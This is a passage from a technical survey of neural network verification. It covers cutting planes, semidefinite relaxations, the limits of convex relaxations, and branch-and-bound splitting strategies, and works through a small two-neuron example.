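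Shmuel and Katz tested joint constraints in Marabou on 344 robustness problems, allowing almost four hours for each. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly as its initial bounding method and 301 with selected joint constraints. With joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, it solved only 94, because computing them took too long. On networks with eight layers of 100 neurons, it solved 33 of 100 problems with DeepPoly, 98 with the selected constraints and none with constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. This last setting did best on only one network, which used products and softmax, where it solved all 36 problems and the selected constraints solved 29. On many easy problems, the extra constraints only slowed Marabou down.

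### Cutting planes

Integer-programming solvers have long used constraints like a1 + a2 ≤ 2, called cutting planes or cuts. A cut excludes some fractional solutions of the LP but no solution in which every δ is 0 or 1. It can combine weighted sums, outputs and on-off variables from any layers of the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed that an ordinary integer-programming solver could easily solve some problems on which the best neural network verifiers timed out, sometimes without any splitting, and identified cuts as a crucial feature the verifiers lacked.

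Their method, GCP-CROWN, adds cuts to linear bound propagation. Each cut gets its own dual weight β ≥ 0, and the backward pass adjusts the coefficients of the variables in the cut. In the example, for β between 0 and 1,

a1 + a2 ≤ (1 − β)(a1 + a2) + 2β ≤ 3(1 − β) + 2β = 3 − β.

Every such β gives a valid bound. Gradient steps can raise β the same way they tune the slopes, and β = 1/2 is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

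An integer-programming solver, with its own splitting turned off, generates the cuts on CPUs while bound propagation uses them on a GPU. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool of VNN-COMP 2021.

The solver is also the method's weak point. On large networks it may not produce a single cut before time runs out. BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, developed as a remedy, gets its cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Suppose the property holds whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so the verifier can add

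δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1

to all its other subproblems. Unlike an ordinary cut, this one may exclude real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe.

In the two-neuron network, y is at most 2 if either neuron is off. This gives the cuts δ1 ≥ 1 and δ2 ≥ 1. Together they force a1 = z1 and a2 = z2 in the LP, so its maximum is 2, which proves the property.

Cuts that involve fewer neurons exclude more of the search space. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that had little influence on a subproblem's proof, and checks that the property still holds without them. It also searches many shallow trees of splits at the start to collect cuts. Zhou and colleagues obtained hundreds of useful cuts this way, including on large image networks trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where GCP-CROWN's solver was too slow. However, BICCOS has no cuts to add until some splitting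 has succeeded.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU also has an exact description that uses multiplication:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) = 0.

The equation forces a to equal either 0 or z. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, turned this description into a relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks. Let v be a vector containing the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs. The matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, so the equation above is linear in the entries of the matrix. The relaxation replaces vvᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix M, meaning that wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The entries of M need not be products of actual numbers, but the value M gives for the square of any weighted sum of the variables still can't be negative.

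For the two-neuron network, let s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2. Adding the two neurons' equations gives

s² + d² = 2·x1·s + 2·x2·d.

Since (x2 − d)² is not negative, 2·x2·d is at most x2² + d². Substituting this and using the input limits gives s² ≤ 2s + 1, so s ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The same reasoning works for the matrix M, and 1 + √2 is the relaxation's maximum. This bound isn't exact, but it proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split or a specially chosen cut. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can give tighter bounds than a semidefinite one, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

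The matrix has a row for every neuron, and each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with better solvers and hardware. Computing the hidden neurons' intervals this way is also too slow, and loose intervals make the relaxation much weaker in deep networks.

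#### Semidefinite bounds inside propagation

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids the large matrix by using the semidefinite relaxation only to derive better linear bounds for each layer. It is designed for input regions that are balls in Euclidean distance. The corners of the smallest box around such a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of input values, or about 55 times as far for 3,072 pixel values. SDP-CROWN keeps an axis-aligned ellipsoid for each layer instead of a box, and adds one parameter per layer to the backward pass.

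A layer's weights usually rotate the ellipsoid, and enclosing the result in another ellipsoid with parallel axes can make it much wider. Chiu and colleagues' newer method keeps the rotated shape. They distinguish geometric loss, from enclosing the possible weighted sums in too large a set, from functional loss, which comes from using poor linear bounds over that set. The loss in the two-neuron network is entirely geometric. The linear upper bound has the correct maximum, 4, over the full square of z1 and z2, but the network can only reach the diamond inside that square.

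Describing the rotated shape exactly would bring back a large semidefinite constraint. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is faster to check, which loses some precision but keeps the bound valid. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. These gains are for ball-shaped input sets, while box-shaped sets remain the more common test.

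#### Doubly non-negative relaxations

Another line of work tightens the semidefinite relaxation. In the matrix that attains 2.41 for the two-neuron network, the entry for the product of a1 − z1 and a2 − z2 is about −0.21. Neither factor can be negative, so their product can't be either. A doubly non-negative relaxation excludes such matrices by requiring every entry that represents a product of non-negative quantities to be at least zero.

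*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact convex formulation of verification, in which the matrix variable must equal BBᵀ for some B with no negative entries. Although convex, the problem is intractable, because even checking whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation is its simplest tractable approximation.

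Solving that relaxation directly is still slow, and Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, ran out of memory when they tried it on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. They therefore write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows linearly with the size of the network instead of quadratically. This makes the problem nonconvex, and a solver may stop at a local optimum below the relaxation's true maximum. That value would not be a safe bound, so a second computation has to find dual weights that certify a bound.

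On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of cases, and the certificate never confirmed a wrong optimum. On wider and deeper networks, the method found the relaxation's true optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on size. But finding the certificate currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the complete procedure doesn't yet scale. Nobody knows whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on large trained networks.

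### Networks on which a relaxation is exact

A relaxation's precision depends on the network as well as on the function it computes, as the capped version of the running example showed for boxes. One can therefore ask which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, require the bounds to be exact on every input box. For functions of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces, they found:

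| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All such functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, with all lower slopes 0 or all 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

The triangle relaxation gives the exact lower bound 1 − r for the function 1 − |x| over [−r, r], on which boxes fail. Its top edges for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2, which add up to r, so |x| is at most r. Boxes give a lower bound of 1 − 2r.

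With two variables, the triangle fails even on max(x1, x2). The obvious network for this function is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs range over [0, 1], the triangle gives

x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. Any network for this function has a point on the line x1 = x2 near which each neuron either stays on, stays off or switches exactly on that line. Close to this point, one can replace the whole network with the obvious one without making the triangle's bounds looser. Since the obvious network fails there, the original must fail too. The result is striking because finding the range of max over a box is trivial: the function never falls when an input rises, so its values at two corners suffice.

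Relating the neuron to its individual inputs solves this case. ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2 on the unit square, which gives the exact maximum of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends the argument to the maximum of any number of inputs.

They also proved that joint relaxations have their own precision barrier, even if they compute the exact convex hull for each layer. In their example, the first layer's outputs (u1, u2) form a triangle with two spikes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. The point (1, 1) is not in the set, but it lies halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains the tips also contains it. The function is 0 there, so the relaxation can't give a lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues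 made the error arbitrarily large by scaling the output weights.

Constraints that span several layers don't remove the barrier either. If each constraint can span only a fixed fraction of the layers, below 100%, then adding enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged leaves no constraint that connects the first and last parts of the network. Mao and colleagues have checked all their proofs by computer.

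They also proved that for any network and input region, some equivalent network has exact bounds under the joint relaxation. Their construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so it requires already knowing the exact bounds. It is also limited evidence for joint relaxations, because on a single fixed region clipping makes even plain boxes exact. The max function is better evidence of their advantage, since there the improvement holds on every box and requires no prior knowledge of the bounds.

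If a verifier splits the region instead, the joint relaxation is exact on any piece that each layer maps to a convex set, even if some neurons are still unstable there. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, splitting with this relaxation never needs more pieces than splitting until every neuron is stable, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes much longer to bound, and computing the exact hull is already impractical for large layers.

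## Branch and bound over input regions and neuron states

A loose relaxation can still prove a property if the verifier applies it to small enough parts of the problem. Branch and bound, which operations researchers have used since 1960, creates these parts by splitting the problem only where the bound is too loose.

### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats four steps:

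1. Take a subproblem from the list. If none is left, the property holds.
2. Compute an upper bound on the output over the subproblem. If the bound does not exceed the threshold, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the subproblem. If an output exceeds the threshold, stop and report that input as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem into smaller ones that together cover it, and add them to the list.

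For step 3, the verifier can try the midpoint of the subproblem or the input at which the relaxation reaches its maximum. In the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation reaches 3 at (1, 1), but the real output there is 2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls this a false alarm, which means the verifier has to split the subproblem.

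Since the parts cover the whole problem, bounds that prove the property on every part prove it for the whole, and the loop is sound whenever its bounding method is. The order in which the verifier processes subproblems affects how soon it finds a counterexample. The order matters much less when the property is true, because the verifier then has to close every subproblem.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents the loop as a search for the exact optimum. This version also records the best output found so far, discards every subproblem whose bound can't beat it, and stops when the remaining gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance. To decide a single property, one can start with the property's threshold as the recorded value.

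### Splitting the input region

The simplest split cuts an input box in two, which tightens every bound from the earlier sections. In interval arithmetic, narrower inputs give narrower intervals in every layer. Linear bounds improve because some neurons become stable and need no relaxation, and because the relaxation gets tighter for neurons that stay unstable. For an unstable neuron, the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line is −ul/(u − l), which halves when l and u do.

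Plain intervals can prove y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network after three cuts. On a box where x1 can reach 1, the upper limits of the two neurons are 1 plus the largest x2 and 1 minus the smallest x2, provided neither is negative, which holds throughout the square. The bound on y is therefore 2 plus the width of the box along x2. The full square gives 4, halves give 3, and quarters give 2.5. A verifier that rounds its bounds outwards would get a bound slightly above 2.5 and have to cut again. Cutting only x1 would not help, because some box would still contain x1 = 1 and give a bound of 4.

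With linear bounds, cuts along x1 work better. Both sums have the same range in each of these boxes, so one upper line serves for both neurons:

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 and z2 | Upper line | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | z/2 + 1 | 3 |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | (z + 2)/3 | 4/3 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2(z + 1)/3 | 8/3 |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 0.6(z + 1) | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 0.8(z + 0.5) | 2.4 |

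The verifier proves the property on [−1, 0] without splitting it further, then splits [0, 1] and proves the property on both halves. These three boxes are enough, even though both neurons are still unstable in all of them.

#### ReluVal

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, built a verifier called ReluVal on repeated bisection of the input box. They proved that if one cuts every input range into N equal parts, interval arithmetic overestimates the width of the output range by at most

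2L·w/N,

where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that depends on the network. The error therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the boxes, though L can be large.

ReluVal improves on plain intervals with "symbolic intervals", a simple form of forward linear bounds. These bounds pass through stable neurons unchanged, but at an unstable neuron ReluVal replaces the lower linear function with 0 and, in most cases, the upper one with a constant. Bisecting the input therefore also helps by making more neurons stable, so that they keep their linear functions. In Wang and colleagues' example of a small steering network, the output must be at most 20. Plain intervals give [0, 22] on the whole input region and [2, 20] when it is split into two halves, while symbolic intervals give [6, 16] without splitting the input.

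Some inputs don't need to be split. ReluVal bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input, treating the slope of an unstable ReLU as anything from 0 to 1. If the derivative can't change sign, the extreme outputs occur at the ends of that input's range, so two fixed values can replace the range. This check alone solves the two-neuron network. The derivative with respect to x1 lies between 0 and 2, so y is largest at x1 = 1. The sums there are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2. Neither can be negative and they add up to 2, so the maximum of y is 2.

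If a box still isn't proved safe, ReluVal tests its midpoint and then bisects the box along the input with the most influence on the output, based on that input's range and derivative together. Users can also let it continue after it finds a counterexample, in which case it divides the region into boxes proved safe and boxes that each contain a violation.

On ACAS Xu, ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex. It took less than four hours to prove one property on which Reluplex had timed out after more than five days. Some of this speedup probably came from using several processor cores, which is easy because the boxes are independent. Wang and colleagues also found that some counterexamples from Reluplex were wrong because of rounding. ReluVal avoids such errors by rounding every interval outwards.

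### Splitting neurons

A neuron split divides a subproblem into the inputs with z ≥ 0 and those with z ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each part, so the neuron needs no relaxation and no longer adds to the error.

For the two-neuron network, linear bounds give 3 at the start. Splitting the first neuron produces two cases:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 2, and the verifier closes this case.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then y ≤ z1 + (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3, which is no improvement.

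Splitting the second neuron in the open case gives y = x1 + x2 if z2 ≤ 0 and y = 2·x1 if z2 ≥ 0. Neither can exceed 2, so the property holds. The verifier has computed five bounds and closed three subproblems, just as it did with linear bounds and cuts along x1. But these bounds are exact, whereas the worst bound on the three boxes was 2.4.

The first split also shows that fixing one neuron doesn't always lower the overall bound. The point (1, 1) satisfies z1 ≥ 0, and the error there comes entirely from the second neuron. If the verifier had split only the second neuron, the same would have happened at (1, −1).

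### Earlier verifiers as cases of the loop

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that verifiers from different research communities all ran this loop. An integer-programming solver also runs it. For the two-neuron network, the solver's five linear programs give the same five bounds as the neuron splits above.

The SMT-based verifiers look less similar at first. Reluplex repairs violated ReLUs one at a time, and Planet, another SMT-based tool from 2017, assigns each neuron a state and checks whether the partial assignment is possible. Both can be described by what they split and how they bound. The table adds ReluVal and its successor Neurify, which *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* introduced:

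| Verifier | Splits | Bounding method |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | neurons it has repaired too often | linear constraints, with a ≤ u in place of the triangle's top edge |
| Planet | neurons, in no particular order | triangle relaxation |
| ReluVal | inputs | symbolic intervals |
| Neurify | neurons | linear programs |

Reluplex's repairs correspond to step 3, since a successful series of repairs ends in a counterexample. Planet has no such step and reports a counterexample only after it has fixed every neuron's state. But Planet's relaxation is tighter. Its triangle gives a first bound of 3 on the two-neuron network, while Reluplex, with a ≤ u as the only upper limit, gets 4.

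This description made it easy to swap one part at a time. Bunel and colleagues tested combinations on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using one processor core and a two-hour limit. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, solved 79.26%. Their best method, BaBSB, solved 98.40% within one hour. It uses a quick trial bound to choose which dimension of the input box to cut, then bounds the pieces with linear programs. The comparison slightly favours their methods, which used a commercial LP solver that may be faster than the one in Reluplex and Planet.

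Most of the gain came from better bounds and a better choice of cut. Cutting the longest side of the box did only a little better than splitting neurons in a fixed order. But the fixed-order method did much better than Planet, which uses the same kind of split and the same relaxation. The difference was that Planet computes the hidden neurons' intervals once, whereas Bunel and colleagues recomputed them for every subproblem. Their method took about 1.7 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.0015 for Planet, but needed far fewer subproblems.

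The ranking changed on image networks. Bunel and colleagues later added two MNIST networks, with 784 inputs and 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs. They first tested easier properties, which an integer-programming solver could settle within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved only some of these in the same time. Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and the method that recomputed all the hidden intervals with linear programs solved none, the last because the recomputation took too long. BaBSR splits neurons according to a quick estimate of the benefit and uses hidden intervals that are much faster to compute. On the larger network, it outperformed the integer-programming solver throughout. On the smaller one, it led on easy properties but fell slightly behind on the hardest.

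These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Each subproblem required solving a linear program, which took more than five seconds on the larger MNIST network, and Bunel and colleagues identified this as the main bottleneck. Current tools avoid most of these programs by propagating linear bounds on a GPU.

### Inputs or neurons

An input split is easy to carry out because it changes only two numbers and produces another box. Every method can bound a box, whatever activation functions the network uses, and the split can shrink all the hidden intervals. A neuron split fixes the state of one neuron and may tighten the bounds in later layers, but it does not change those in earlier layers unless the verifier accounts for the new constraint on the inputs.

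Input splitting scales poorly with the number of inputs because each split narrows only one dimension. If a neuron depends equally on 3,072 pixel values, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's interval by one part in 6,144. To halve the interval, the verifier has to halve every pixel's range, which turns one box into 2^3072 boxes. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so halving every range produces 32 boxes. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* notes that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only neuron splits for the same reason.

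A neuron split can have a large effect whatever the input dimension, because its boundary follows a bend in the network's function. In the example, the boundaries are the square's diagonals, which no finite set of boxes can reproduce. An image network has thousands of neurons that could be split, so the choice of neuron matters more, as the failures on MNIST suggest.

A small number of inputs doesn't always favour input splitting, though. Bunel and colleagues built 81 artificial problems with only 5 to 25 inputs, in which neurons of the same layer respond to nearly the same combination of values. Their two input-splitting methods did worst there, and the integer-programming solver did best. BaBSR also did poorly. Its estimate assumes that splitting one neuron leaves the others in its layer unchanged, but in these networks fixing one neuron can nearly fix several more.

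### When splitting is complete

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes branching as what makes an incomplete bounding method complete. This is true in most practical cases, but each kind of split has an exception.

For input splitting, the problem is a property that holds with nothing to spare. If the true maximum is below the threshold by some margin, ReluVal's error bound guarantees that small enough boxes will prove the property. The property y ≤ 2 has no margin. Plain intervals give 2 plus the width of the box along x2, which is above 2 for every box, so the loop would go on forever. Linear bounds fail too. Consider a box with one corner at (1, 1), width s along x1 and width t along x2. In this box z2 ranges from −s to t, so the second neuron is unstable, and its upper line puts the bound at (1, 1) at

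2 + st/(s + t).

This exceeds 2 however small the box is. Neuron splitting proves y ≤ 2 after two splits because all three of its final bounds are exactly 2.

Neuron splitting on a ReLU network has to end, since there are finitely many neurons and each needs at most one split along any path. But the verifier may reach the end without an answer. Suppose that it fixes neurons and then bounds the resulting linear function over the original input box, ignoring the condition that defines each case. Take the same two neurons with a different output,

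f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − x1,

and the property f ≤ 1.5. The true maximum is 1, and linear bounds with the best slopes give 2. If the verifier splits the second neuron first, the case z2 ≥ 0 has

f ≤ (z1/2 + 1) − z2 − x1 = 1.5·x2 − 1.5·x1 + 1 ≤ 4,

which is worse than before. Splitting the first neuron as well leaves f = x2 − 2·x1 in one case and f = 2·x2 − x1 in the other. Over the square, both reach 3 at (−1, 1). The verifier can't prove the property, and it has no neurons left to split. Yet z2 = −2 at (−1, 1), so this point doesn't belong to either case.

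In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues pointed out this gap and noted that some earlier papers had assumed completeness. They proved that neuron splitting with propagated bounds alone is incomplete, and that checking the final cases with an LP solver restores completeness. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, so an LP that includes all the split constraints is exact. Either its maximum is within the threshold, its solution is a real counterexample, or the constraints contradict each other and the case is empty. In the example, the LP's maximum is 1 in both unresolved cases.

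Empty cases are common in larger networks. Suppose the two-neuron network had a third neuron with the sum x1 + 0.5. Together, z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 imply x1 ≥ 0, which forces the third neuron on, so the case with the first two neurons on and the third off is empty. Ordinary bound propagation treats the neurons separately, so it would go on bounding, and perhaps splitting, a case that contains no inputs, which never happens with input splitting.

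Calling an LP solver for every subproblem would be slow, so Xu and colleagues do it only where necessary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the constraints in the backward pass itself. If z2 ≥ 0 in a subproblem, then adding βz2 to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0. For the two unresolved cases above, β = 1 cancels the term −z2, leaving

f ≤ −x1 ≤ 1 and f ≤ z1 − x1 = x2 ≤ 1.

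Both cases are now closed without an LP. Gradient steps can find β as they do the slopes. With the best weights and fixed hidden intervals, the resulting bound matches that of an LP that includes the split constraints, and the method can detect many empty cases. On standard benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over splitting verifiers that solve an LP for each case.

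### Splitting functions other than the ReLU

Sigmoids, sines and products aren't piecewise linear, so splitting can't remove their relaxation completely, but it can make the relaxation much tighter. Suppose a network squares a quantity z that ranges over [−1, 1]. The tightest line above z² is the constant 1, and the best parallel line below it is 0, so the gap is 1. On [0, 1], the lines z and z − 1/4 enclose the curve with a gap of only 1/4, and by symmetry the gap is the same on [−1, 0]. Each further halving of the interval divides the gap by four.

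*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a system built around such splits. It picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, cuts the neuron's interval [l, u] at a point p, and relaxes the function separately on [l, p] and [p, u]. If the neuron feeds several functions, as in LSTM networks, a single cut tightens the relaxations of all of them. For a product, GenBaB can cut the range of either factor. It enforces the split constraints with β weights.

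For a ReLU, the only sensible choice is p = 0. For other functions, the midpoint can be a poor choice. GeLU, a smoothed ReLU, is almost straight at both ends, so cutting an interval such as [−1, 7] at its midpoint, 3, would leave the whole bend on one side. GenBaB chooses p to minimise the total area between the upper and lower lines over both parts. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible intervals and stores them in a table, so during verification it only looks up the nearest entry. Building the table took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model, and the table is reused for every property of that model.

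Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on problems that plain CROWN could not prove and for which an attack had found no counterexample. The columns give the number of problems that the same verifier proved without and with splitting:

| Network | Problems | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 100 | 16 | 24 |
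| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 100 | 9 | 14 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |

On the sine network, a simpler version that always cut at the midpoint and used an older rule for choosing neurons proved 9. A better rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and optimised cutting points raised it to 60. The cutting points mattered more on the GeLU network, where they raised the number proved from 74 to 82.

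General splits contributed less to the vision transformer result than it appears from the table. Splitting only the network's ReLUs proved 47 of the 67 problems, and adding general splits proved two more. General splits are essential when a network has no ReLUs, and useful when the property is nonlinear. In a benchmark on the control of power plants, for example, the verifier has to bound the grid's physical equations along with the network. GenBaB proved all 22 of the properties for which no attack succeeded, compared with 16 without splitting.

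Akinwande and colleagues use a similar split for vehicles and robots controlled by a neural network. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split the controller's neurons and can also split the range of one coordinate of the vehicle's state at a chosen time step. Every enclosure of the motion equations that depends on this coordinate then applies to a smaller box. They proved that the refined enclosures are never looser than the original ones.

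## Choosing splits and reusing information between subproblems

If every path through a tree of neuron splits takes ten splits to close, the verifier has to bound 2,047 subproblems. If eight splits are enough, it has to bound 511. A verifier can reduce the number of splits by choosing better neurons to split, and it can also reuse the bounds and constraints it already has.

### Scoring the neurons

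BaBSR, the scoring rule of Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each unstable neuron loosens the bound. Suppose that the backward pass gives a neuron's output the coefficient A in an upper bound. If A is positive, the pass uses the neuron's upper line, whose constant term is −ul/(u − l). The neuron therefore adds

max(0, A) · (−ul)/(u − l)

to the constant in the final bound. This is the "intercept" part of the BaBSR score. The full score also takes into account the constants that the layers add to their weighted sums. A split makes the neuron linear, which removes its intercept, so a high score suggests a useful split. Scoring takes little time because the verifier already has A, l and u.

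In the two-neuron network, each neuron has A = 1, l = −2 and u = 2, so both score 1. Together they contribute the constant 2 in y ≤ x1 + 2. Splitting either neuron lowers the bound from 3 to 2 in the off case. In the on case, the bound stays at 3, as the previous section showed, although the neuron's score of 1 might lead one to expect the same drop.

Choosing by intercept can also miss the best neuron to split. In the capped network, y′ = 2 − ReLU(v) with v = 2 − y. If the lower line for the ReLU of v has slope 1, the upper bound on y′ is 3. This ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the pass uses its lower line, which has no constant term, and its intercept score is 0. But splitting it alone solves the problem, because y′ equals 2 when v ≤ 0 and 2 − v, which is at most 2, when v ≥ 0. Splitting either of the neurons that score 1 leaves a case where the upper bound is still 3.

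### Trying splits before choosing one

Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR scores to shortlist neurons. It then provisionally splits each candidate, bounds both cases, and chooses the neuron with the best result. This takes two bound computations per candidate, but it measures the effect of a split that BaBSR only estimates.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extends the trial to two levels. After splitting a candidate, the verifier uses an ordinary rule to pick a second neuron in each case, splits it, and judges the candidate by the four resulting subproblems. The two-neuron network shows why this could help. One split gives bounds of 2 and 3, so it does not seem to improve the worse case. After the second split, every bound is at most 2.

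The method also needs a way to combine the results from different cases. In Marabou, the measure is the number of previously unstable neurons whose state each case fixes. If one case fixes a neurons and the other b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a case that has barely improved will need many more splits. α,β-CROWN computes the measure from the neurons' bounds instead. It adds the candidate's immediate score to half of a similar combination of the scores one level down.

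Each two-level trial takes six bound computations, so choosing one split from ten candidates, as in the Marabou experiments, takes 60. The method therefore uses lookahead only for the first five levels of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and a faster rule below them.

The table shows how many problems Marabou solved within 30 minutes each. Pseudo-impact is Marabou's own rule, which estimates a split's effect on the total ReLU violation.

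| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP, properties about activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys, networks for computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The 57% gain on NAP with BaBSR is the largest, but it depends on the number of lookahead levels. Using four or six levels instead of five lowered the number of problems solved from 47 to 36. That is still more than the 30 solved without lookahead, but it suggests that some of the gain was luck. On easy problems, lookahead can take more time than it saves. It increased the time for one NAP problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On one hard NN4Sys problem, it cut the time from 538 seconds to 66, including the seven seconds spent on lookahead.

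The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, probably because FSB already tries one level of splits. On six image networks with 1,072 problems in total, FSB solved 617 and lookahead solved 619. Lookahead reduced the average solving time on every network, by 4% to 22%. Graph neural networks can also choose splits, but they must be trained in advance and tend to depend on the kind of problems they were trained on.

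A trial can also produce facts that stay useful after the verifier undoes it. Suppose a neuron's lower limit is −1, but it rises to 0.1 in one trial case and 0.3 in the other. The two cases cover the whole subproblem, so the neuron is on throughout, whichever split the verifier chooses. Without this step, Marabou's average time on the NN4Sys problems it solved rose from 115 to 148 seconds, although nothing changed on NAP. The lookahead paper leaves the step out of α,β-CROWN and calls it unsound there, because that tool's adaptive slopes can make a bound looser after a split. This seems too strict, because a limit that is valid in both cases is valid for their union, even though a looser bound may fix fewer neurons.

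### Which subproblem comes first

The rules so far decide where to split. A separate decision is which of the open subproblems to work on next. The simplest answer is to take them in the order in which they were created. Oliva, a system by Zhang and colleagues, instead starts with those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks an open subproblem by

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · m/m_max,

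where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, m is the amount by which the bound misses a proof, and m_max is the largest such amount. A large m suggests that the real output may cross the threshold as well. Depth counts because the relaxation gets tighter with every split, so a deep subproblem that still fails is more suspicious than a shallow one. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, depth/K is tiny, so the order then depends almost entirely on m.

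The greedy version of Oliva starts at the root and follows the higher-ranked child at each step until it reaches a subproblem it has not yet split. This can keep it in the wrong part of the tree for a long time. A second version therefore borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some unpromising moves early on. It sometimes chooses a child at random, with a probability that falls as the search continues and as the difference in rank grows.

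Zhang and colleagues tested both the greedy and annealing versions of Oliva on 690 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version solved 510. A baseline that used the same bounds and splitting rule, but processed subproblems in the order they were created, solved 276. Oliva's median speed-up over the baseline was about 2.2 times and the largest was 81 times, though it was much slower on some problems.

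Oliva's advantage came from false properties. On properties that both methods proved, it took about as long as the baseline. This is expected, because a proof has to close every branch, whatever the order.

These results probably overstate the benefit for current tools. α,β-CROWN solved only 307 of the problems in the same experiment, but it is designed to run on a GPU, and Zhang and colleagues describe an eight-core machine without mentioning one. Tools also commonly run a gradient-based attack before they start splitting. The attack may find many of the same counterexamples sooner, so ordering matters most for the ones it misses.

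### Skipping levels of the tree

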